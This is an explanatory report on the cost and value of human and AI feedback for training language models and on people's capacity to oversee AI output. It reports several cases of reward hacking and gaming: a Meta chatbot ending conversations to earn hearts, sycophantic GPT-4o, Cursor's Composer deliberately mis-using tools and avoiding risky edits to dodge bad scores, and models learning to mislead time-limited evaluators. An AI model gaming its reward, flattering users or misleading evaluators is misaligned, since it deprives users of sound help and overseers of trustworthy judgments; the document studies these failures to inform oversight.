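| Judge is right | Bits per comparison | Cost per bit at $5 a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | $5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | $9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | $18 |
| 70% | 0.12 | $42 |
| 50% | 0 | – |

A judge who is right 90% of the time provides about four and a half times as much information per judgment as one who is right 70% of the time. If both take 10 minutes per judgment and the weaker judge earns $30 an hour, the better one is worth up to $134 an hour. This is a good reason to hire specialists when generalists struggle, but not when generalists are already right 90% of the time.

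Rankings look like good value by this measure. Under the earlier time model, a simple comparison takes 4.5 minutes and a ranking of four answers takes up to 10.5. At $30 an hour, a perfect judge costs $2.25 per bit for comparisons and about $1.15 per bit for rankings. If the judge finds the best and worst answers but guesses the order of the middle two, the ranking provides 1 bit less than the full 4.6, and the cost rises only to about $1.46 per bit.

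Binary feedback carries less than one bit per label when most answers pass. If 90% of answers deserve a thumbs up, even a perfect annotator supplies only 0.47 bits per label on average, because the developer could have guessed most of the verdicts.

The calculation also helps a developer decide whether to pay for repeat labels. Three judges who are each right 90% of the time provide 0.86 bits if they all judge the same pair, but 1.59 bits if they each judge a different pair. For judges who are right 70% of the time, the figures are 0.31 and 0.36, so repetition wastes much less. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that under certain assumptions a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on repeat labels. Repeat labels are still useful for measuring the judges' accuracy.

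Developers can get more from each comparison by choosing the pairs carefully. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated judges comparing 100 items of known quality. Their best method paired items that seemed nearly equal in each round, because a predictable result adds little information. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The advantage might be smaller with real annotators, who often take longer to judge close pairs. Developers also have to wait for each round of results before choosing the next pairs.

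### Why bits are an imperfect guide

Bits measure how much a label reduces uncertainty, whether or not the model needed to know the answer. A comparison showing which of two jokes is funnier counts as much as one identifying a dangerous dose of medicine. The formula also assumes that annotators' mistakes are random. If they consistently prefer longer answers, their labels can carry a lot of information about length rather than quality.

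The value of a demonstration is especially hard to measure in bits. A 300-word answer contains hundreds of bits, but many of them encode arbitrary choices of phrasing. Training experiments don't show one demonstration to be worth anything close to the hundreds of comparisons that its bit count would suggest.

Even a label's effect on a reward model is an unreliable guide to how much it will improve the final model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used two different prompts to have a model label pairs of summaries, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. The first reward model matched human preferences on 77.9% of new pairs and the second on 74.2%. But people preferred summaries from the summarizer trained with the second reward model 59% of the time. A developer therefore has to train a final model using a batch of labels, and test that model, to find out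 what the batch is worth.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran this kind of test more than 1,000 times. They used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and four tasks: summarizing, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving primary school maths problems. For budgets of up to 20,000 examples, they allotted 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget to demonstrations and the rest to preference pairs. They trained on the demonstrations first and then on the pairs, usually with direct preference optimization.

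Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixture usually contained more pairs than demonstrations. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Spending nothing on demonstrations was a mistake, particularly in maths. The original models often gave an answer without any working, and preference training was poor at teaching them a new step-by-step style because it tends to keep a model close to its starting point. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before collecting comparisons fixed the problem and raised maths scores by 15 to 20%. A small number of demonstrations can make later comparisons more useful.

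These results assume that a demonstration and a pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the relative cost for maths and instruction following, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a pair to a pair costing five times as much as a demonstration. Under most ratios, it was still worth buying some demonstrations and then mostly pairs. At larger budgets, demonstrations remained attractive only when they were much cheaper than pairs.

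WebGPT's times imply a demonstration-to-comparison ratio of 1.5:1, and GDPval's imply nearly 4:1. Both are well within the range that favours comparing pairs. But with three judges per pair, WebGPT's ratio falls to 1:2, which is closer to the conditions that favour demonstrations. A developer that needs several opinions on every pair should therefore be more willing to pay for written demonstrations.

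The researchers simulated purchases instead of hiring annotators. They used public datasets and answers generated with GPT-4o, which also judged the results for two of the tasks. Training started from models with no post-training, so the threshold of 1,000 examples may not apply to a chatbot that has already learned from many demonstrations. The general pattern plausibly holds for larger models, but the threshold could be quite different.

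### Training on yes-or-no labels

If comparisons are better value than demonstrations, binary labels might be better still, since the annotator reads only one answer. At $30 an hour, a simple binary label costs $1.25 and a comparison costs $2.25 under the earlier time model.

The best-known way to train on such labels is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each labelled answer, it calculates r, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under a frozen copy. It compares r with z, a measure of how far the model has moved from the copy overall. Leaving out the weights, the loss is

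1 − σ(β(r − z)) for an answer marked good

1 − σ(β(z − r)) for an answer marked bad

Here σ is the logistic function and β controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when good answers rise above the reference point z and bad answers fall below it. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. A developer can give good and bad labels different weights, which helps when one is much more common.

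The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer already far from z has little influence. This protects the model from some accidental clicks, but it can also leave a correct label with almost no effect when the label contradicts a strong tendency in the model.

Raghavendra and colleagues found similar patterns with KTO and direct preference optimization, including the benefit of starting with some demonstrations. But both methods used the same preference datasets, in which every good answer was paired with a worse one. The experiment therefore supports KTO as a training method, but it doesn't show that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from people who saw only one answer are as useful as comparisons.

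### The price of AI feedback

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human data was the only viable option when developers first trained models on preferences. In the best-known estimate of the saving from AI feedback, Lee and colleagues put the 2023 cost of a preference label at $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4.

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of a human label at $0.67 using Google Cloud's price list. Google charged about 11 cents to classify 50 words, and a Reddit post with two summaries averaged 304 words. At $30 an hour, $0.67 buys 80 seconds of work, enough to read 304 words but not to check anything. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training annotators. Raghavendra and colleagues later cited the $0.67 as what the labels had cost, which makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

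The AI price has since fallen to about a tenth of a cent. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 for each preference label from GPT-4o in February 2025. In 2026, Hakimi and colleagues paid GPT-5.2's price of $28 to label whether 25,974 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, also $0.0011 each. The TikTok labels were yes-or-no judgments of very short texts, so comparing two long answers would cost more. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns against treating the price a company charges for its model as the full cost of running it.

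Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of human labels for the same project at $0.083 each. They divided the total cost by 5,000 comments, but 1,200 of those comments had three or six judges each. Dividing by the number of judgments, about 8,150, gives a cost of about $0.05 each. Even at that price, the AI label was nearly 50 times cheaper.

Hakimi and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against human verdicts. The classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels considerably outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels. The researchers estimated that the GPT-5.2 labels cost roughly a tenth as much as the human labels, or about a seventh as much if counted by judgment.

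GPT-5.2's advantage over human labels depended on how the task was worded. The model did well when it answered the same two questions as the human annotators: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. With one broad question, it marked 30% of comments as hostile instead of 22%, and the advantage disappeared. The two-question version came from work on human annotation, because people in a pilot had also agreed poorly on a single broad question.

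For preferences, Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback could match human feedback in training. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback, and they had no clear preference between the two trained models. In a harmlessness test, the model trained on AI feedback gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human feedback. Combining both kinds of label did not improve summaries further. The tasks were simple by current standards, and the AI judge was Google's PaLM 2, which is now very old.

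### Mistakes that extra AI labels don't fix

Human labels tend to be noisier but less biased than AI labels, according to a rule of thumb in the Manning edition of Lambert's book. Collecting more labels can average out noise but not bias. In the TikTok study, for example, some of the models and prompts too often marked comments about border control and economic competition as hostile, and more labels from the same model would contain the same mistake.

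Asking several models helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the size of the panel and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0.3, a panel of 32 is worth about three independent judges, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 3.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* makes the same general point, that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes.

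A developer therefore needs some human labels to discover what its AI judges consistently get wrong. It doesn't need them for every item.

### Sending only the hard items to people

A developer could have a model label everything and pay people to correct only the labels that are likely to be wrong. The challenge is to find those labels without already knowing the right answers.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on AI labels and looks for pairs where the two disagree. When the AI judge's preference fits a pattern the reward model has learned, the reward model scores the preferred response well above the other, and the label is probably right. If the two scores are nearly equal, there is no clear pattern, and people review the pair. If the preferred response scores well below the other, the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, so the method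 reverses it. The method then retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

On two public datasets, Xu and colleagues matched the quality of full human annotation with only 6% to 7% of the human labels. Models trained on this data beat models trained on the fully human-labelled data, perhaps because the method also leaves out doubtful pairs. The method depends on the AI judge being roughly right to begin with, which the researchers check by showing people a very small sample of the easy pairs.

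The saving in money would be smaller than the saving in labels if hard pairs take longer. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 comparisons:

| Method | Human labels | Hours | Wages at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 10,000 | 1,667 | $50,000 |
| People judge 7%, at 10 minutes each | 700 | 117 | $3,500 |
| People judge 7%, at 30 minutes each | 700 | 350 | $10,500 |

The AI labels would add about $11 at a tenth of a cent each. Even if the hard pairs take three times as long and need an annotator who earns three times as much, the total is about $31,500, well below $50,000.

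Another approach is to use a few human labels to guide AI labelling of many similar items. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a set of 40 million preference pairs this way. People carefully checked a small number of pairs. Whenever the reward model got one of these wrong, the researchers looked for similar unchecked pairs, and AI judges labelled them using the closest human-checked examples. This first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels.

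The largest dataset can still involve demanding human work. Liu and colleagues' annotators followed detailed guidelines for each pair and had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. Unlike NVIDIA's annotators, they could use a language model, as long as they made the final judgment themselves. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. Much of the raw material came from public preference data, though, so earlier projects had already paid for some of the human work.

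*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) needed even fewer labels. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to extend a few human labels to unlabelled pairs. In one test, people preferred a model trained this way from about 500 human labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons. That result comes from 250 comparisons by four annotators, and other training methods gained less.

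Hard items sometimes go to AI models instead of people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends them to a stronger model, and people label only the original training data. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), three AI judges score everything, another AI judge checks the resulting pairs, and two people audit a sample.

People can also measure how well an AI judge performs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human preferences. The paper's method uses three cheap models to help decide what people should check, and it reaches a given precision with fewer human labels than the alternatives tested. The human labels came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

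### Feedback from users

Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid, as are the users who click thumbs up in ChatGPT. Each click carries very little information, but a large product can collect an enormous number of them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can add to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand received one.

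At that rate, whether a message received a heart provides at most 0.011 bits of information. A million messages could still provide as much information as 21,000 comparisons by people who are right 90% of the time, which would cost more than $100,000 at $5 each. The calculation again doesn't account for what the information is about, and hearts mostly reflect tone.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, and combined it with two others that scored helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users:

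| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful. It also began to end conversations unnecessarily, because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The paper's summary emphasizes the 28% gain in reactions, but the version that produced it lost the most helpfulness. The gain is also small in absolute terms, from about 1.0 to 1.3 reactions per thousand messages.

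Hearts also penalized proper refusals, since few people like being refused. Meta used reward models trained on annotators' comparisons to limit these problems. User feedback therefore supplemented paid feedback in this project, and it probably made the paid safety labels more important.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

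OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the problem worse. The company also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors. It didn't publish a test that separates the effects of these changes, so we can't say that the thumbs data was the only cause.

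The same bias affected the decision to release the model. A small user trial went well, partly because OpenAI measured it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and similar signals. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. It later concluded that the testers had noticed something important that its other measures had missed.

### Feedback from people at work

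Users of programming tools give more informative feedback because they have a job to finish. Someone who keeps a suggested change has some reason to think it works, and someone who fixes it has supplied an edit. Many of these users are software engineers, whom a lab would otherwise pay around $60 an hour, plus the vendor's markup.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe using this feedback to train the coding model in Cursor. They can release a new version every five hours. In a trial, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

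Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. The researchers had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make such mistakes on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Even when feedback is free, a lab has to pay engineers to fix problems like these.

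The choice of signal also matters. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tried to maximize the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers accepted. This could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters remain in the code later, which is harder to increase with trivial suggestions.

### Which paid work do these substitutes replace?

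AI feedback is replacing human feedback for simple judgments that follow a written rule. The clearest example is labelling hateful or violent text, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI. OpenAI paid between $0.45 and $1.61 a passage, hundreds of times what Hakimi and colleagues paid per short comment to use GPT-5.2. That gap is too large for lower wages to close in any country. Using AI spares people from reading disturbing material, but it also removes work that some of them needed.

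Ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers are next. A developer that uses routing might need a tenth of the human labels it used to buy. The pairs left for people are harder, so generalists lose more of the work than specialists do. Users' reactions compete with paid ratings of tone and style, and users' edits compete with some paid evaluation of code.

| Paid work | Cheaper substitute | What people still do |
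|---|---|---|
| Labelling text by a written rule | AI labels | Write the rule and label a test set |
| Comparing ordinary answers | AI labels, users' votes | Judge hard pairs and audit the rest |
| Rating tone and style | Users' reactions | Check that popular answers are also right |
| Reviewing everyday code | Users' kept or rejected edits | Judge work that few users attempt |
| Writing standard answers | Answers from existing models | Demonstrate what models can't yet do |
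| Scoring with a rubric | AI scoring | Write and update the rubric |

Models can replace some human-written demonstrations. OpenAI now trains its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Paying a person for an answer is worthwhile mainly when no available model could write one as good, and the number of such tasks shrinks as models improve.

The number of AI labels, however, greatly overstates the number of jobs lost. Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs, and paying people $5 to label each one would have cost $130 million. They would never have bought that many human labels, so most of the AI labels replaced nobody's work. Cheap labels can even create some paid work, because a developer that trains on millions of them has more to check. But checking takes far fewer hours per label than the work it replaces, and it requires better judgment.

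## How do format choices affect people's capacity to oversee AI?

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI output that qualified people can judge accurately in a given time. The feedback format affects how long each judgment takes, how many people can make it and how often they are right. Models now do much of the routine judging, so human judgment is most useful for finding what the models get wrong.

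### A week of expert judgment

The calculation is simple:

outputs checked = (people × hours each) / (hours per judgment × judges per output)

The number of judges per output is the adjustment for accuracy, since a developer needs more opinions when each judge makes more mistakes.

Mercor has about 30,000 active contractors. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, according to Fortune (2026). In GDPval, OpenAI found that comparing an AI model's work with a professional's took about an hour. If all of Mercor's contractors spent 10 hours a week on such comparisons, they would make 300,000 judgments a week, enough to judge 100,000 AI outputs three times each. At 40 hours a week, they could judge 400,000 outputs three times each.

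These experts aren't interchangeable, however. If they were divided evenly among GDPval's 44 occupations, they could check only about 2,300 outputs a week in each. Many also spend their time writing rubrics and demonstrations instead of judging. But Mercor is only one vendor, so the total capacity across vendors is higher.

Accuracy makes a large difference to the result. If judges make mistakes independently and the developer takes a majority vote, the same 300,000 judgments cover very different numbers of outputs:

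| Each judge is right | Judges needed for about 90% accuracy | Outputs checked in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1 | 300,000 |
| 80% | 3 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 9 | 33,000 |
| 60% | About 40 | 7,500 |

Majority votes by real judges are less accurate than they would be if the judges' errors were independent, because people often make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual votes, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time.

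Even the optimistic figure of 100,000 outputs is far below what models produce. The Skywork-Reward-V2 project kept 26 million AI-labelled pairs for a single reward model. Mercor's contractors would need more than 14 weeks to check them, if one person spent ten minutes on each pair. A hypothetical chatbot that gave a billion answers a week would produce 10,000 answers for every one the experts could check.

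People can still learn a lot from a random sample. If they check n outputs and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

3 / (n × d)

where d is the share of faulty outputs that they would recognise. With 100,000 outputs and perfect judges, the limit is 3 in 100,000. If the judges recognise only 35% of faults, it rises to about 9 in 100,000. And if nobody can recognise a certain kind of fault, d is zero and no sample is large enough.

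### Speed, reasons and reuse

Binary feedback increases n but often reduces d. An expert who spends 2.5 minutes on each verdict can check 24 times as many outputs as one who spends an hour. This works well for finding insults or missing attachments. But if a spreadsheet formula refers to the wrong row, the 30,000 experts could give 7.2 million quick verdicts in a week and miss the fault every time. Comparing two outputs can also hide a fault that they share.

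A critique takes longer to write, but it can save the next reviewer time. Someone who reads "cell F212 uses last year's revenue" can check that claim in a minute without auditing the whole spreadsheet. The developer may then need one full review and one short check instead of three full reviews.

*Counsel* (2026) goes further by having models write the critiques. Three AI judges marked errors in step-by-step records of AI agents at work, and annotators then decided whether each judge had found a real error and described it correctly. To save time, the annotators saw only records in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This design measures precision (the share of reported errors that are real) well but recall (the share of real errors that the judges report) poorly. If the judges flag only 60% of the faulty records, even perfect annotators will miss the other 40%.

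Rubrics can cover far more output than any other format. At 10 hours each, the contractors' 300,000 hours would produce 30,000 rubrics, and if a model used each one to score 1,000 answers, they would cover 30 million answers. But a rubric only lists faults that its writer thought of, so a model that learns to satisfy it may fail in other ways.

The model also has to apply the expert's criteria correctly. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, giving GPT-4o the detailed instructions written for human experts didn't consistently bring its ratings closer to theirs. GPT-4o still agreed with the experts on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other, so the study recommends it as a supplement when experts are scarce. People therefore still need to check some rubric scores, ideally including perfect ones, because an unforeseen fault would go unnoticed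 there.

### Three minutes to catch a wrong answer

A short time limit raises the number of judgments per hour, but it can lower accuracy enough to make the extra judgments worthless. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write tests for it. Participants earned more for correct verdicts.

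The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. The training barely improved the models' correctness, but the evaluators approved the later outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Score from a reward model built for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
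| Reading | Score from a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they recognised fell from 59% to 35%, so the same people working the same hours would find about 40% fewer errors.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the drop, since evaluators used the full three minutes in both versions of the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

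Later work casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code. They found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. The model in training usually saw only the start of the passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of examples. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

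Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern didn't return. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The original researchers told them they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't read everything either, but their paper hadn't mentioned this.

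The human results are still relevant to time limits. Even before reinforcement learning, evaluators approved more than 40% of the wrong answers in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. A vendor that sets a similar limit for work that takes longer to check is effectively asking annotators to judge how convincing the work sounds.

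Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each output was correct. They didn't test whether critiques or highlighted errors would have been more reliable, so the experiment supports longer time limits more clearly than any particular format.

### Judging with an AI critic

AI assistance could increase people's capacity to oversee AI by pointing out faults they would otherwise miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code ChatGPT had written, so that the location of each added bug was known. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each critique.

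CriticGPT caught many more of the added bugs than the contractors. On code with natural errors, people preferred the AI models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, and partly to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries. They believe better human reviewers exist, but these contractors were typical of the people who trained ChatGPT.

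The critic models also invented bugs and complained about trivia more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, with fewer false complaints than the model alone. But their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the critic had picked out suspicious answers for the first group. But picking out suspicious answers is itself useful to a developer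 deciding what its reviewers should check.

Most of the code in the study was short, unlike the large projects that AI agents now work on, and OpenAI didn't train a model on the assisted judgments to see whether it improved.

### When the assistant is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Automation bias also makes extra judges less useful, because people who defer to the same assistant repeat its mistakes.

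Jain and colleagues tested how much of an AI assistant's work people should see. Their fact-checking model was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, more often than people were. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People judged only 15% of the sentences this way, so the same labor could cover almost seven times as many.

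They then gave separate groups different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but it made people significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations worked better:

| On the difficult sentences | No help | Search results and quotations |
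|---|---|---|
| When the model's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the model's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The second gain is too small to be reliable, but people did no worse. Combining the model's confident verdicts with votes from people who had seen the quotations gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

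Two newer studies had different results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helped people review court cases in which one side had failed to respond. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they had to check. With its help, they matched it on most requirements and sometimes did better. They caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from following its good advice than they lost from following its bad advice.

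*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller benefits across nine sets of questions, including graduate-level science and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model, was right 68.9% of the time. Sending its less confident answers to people raised this to only 69.3%, about four more correct answers in 952. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even sending them exactly those items would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. Those items were hard to find because the model was often as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

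Showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions, but by only 5.3 points on the ones the model got wrong, which wasn't statistically significant. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with factual research and long texts but didn't help at all with detecting deception, perhaps because deception is hard to see in separate pieces of a conversation.

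The two sets of results are compatible. Help is most useful when people can check it against something, such as a quotation or a court file, and when the model's confidence indicates where it is likely to be wrong. Volunteers with no physics training have little basis for choosing between two competing explanations of a physics problem.

Researching a model's answers doesn't always correct people's misplaced trust in them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two experiments, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the model was wrong, but not overall. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic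 results and concluded that people had probably helped because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models gain more knowledge.

### The cost of saying no

A feedback format can worsen automation bias by making it more work to disagree with the AI than to agree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. In an example from Eckman and colleagues' course slides, the table shows 533 but the AI suggestion is 523. Some participants only had to say whether the suggestion was correct, while others also had to enter the right number whenever they rejected it.

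People who had to correct the suggestions they rejected accepted more wrong ones. Each correction only required typing a number, whereas an annotator who rejects a paragraph of legal advice may have to rewrite it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Adding a compulsory edit to binary feedback made the verdicts less reliable. Annotators are presumably even more tempted to approve under a piece rate or a tight time limit, because making a correction costs them money. A developer that wants both reliable verdicts and corrections could ask one person for the verdict and pay another to make the correction, as NVIDIA did when it gave editing to separate annotators. Requiring a short reason for approvals as well as rejections would also make the two closer in effort, although it would slow down every judgment.

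### Contracts, secrecy and experience

Critics of the industry argue that insecure work wastes evaluators' experience and discourages them from reporting problems. Both effects would reduce oversight capacity even if the number of evaluators and hours worked stayed the same.

The best evidence that experience matters comes from the DeepMind fact-checkers. Between the first and last rounds, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, which made a single practised rater more accurate than a majority vote of five or six newcomers. The practised raters may also have been more careful, since raters in the last round, including those with AI help, averaged 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first. But at those speeds, one practised rater's judgment still takes under 5 minutes, while judgments from five or six newcomers take 13 minutes in total. Part of the improvement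 could come from weaker raters dropping out.

Turnover also directly reduces the time contractors spend making judgments. If each of the 30,000 contractors works 10 hours a week, needs 8 hours of preparation for a project and leaves after four weeks, preparation takes up a fifth of their time. Together they would make the equivalent of 240,000 judgments a week instead of 300,000. If they stayed for 40 weeks, they would make 294,000 a week.

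Workers' accounts suggest that vendors often accept this drawback. In Dzieza's feature, republished by 凤凰网, workers say managers bring in new recruits to replace people who can't meet shorter time limits. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. A retail specialist in the feature was supposed to write questions that would defeat the model, and her client was paying for human work. As her time limit shrank, she asked chatbots to write the questions and another chatbot to check whether they sounded human.

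The evidence about reporting problems is more anecdotal. Chris, the former television writer, saw colleagues mention in the chat channel that a difficult task had run over the time limit, and the next day they were gone. Whatever the reason, others could easily conclude that it was safer to stay quiet. If they do, managers won't learn that the limit is too short for careful work, and they can't tell the hurried labels from careful ones.

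Secrecy makes it harder for workers to raise a problem outside their project. One Mercor agreement allows workers to say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some workers are so worried about breaking such rules that they invent nicknames for projects that already have code names, such as "Poe" for "Raven". An evaluator who notices a dangerous pattern in a model's answers may not know which company built the model, and can't ask people on other projects whether they have seen the same pattern. Developers have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, including protecting unreleased products and keeping test questions out of training data.

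Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators flag ambiguous instructions early, before the same misunderstanding affects thousands of labels. But a reporting channel only helps if someone with the power to act takes the warnings seriously. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though its testers had noticed that something was off about it.

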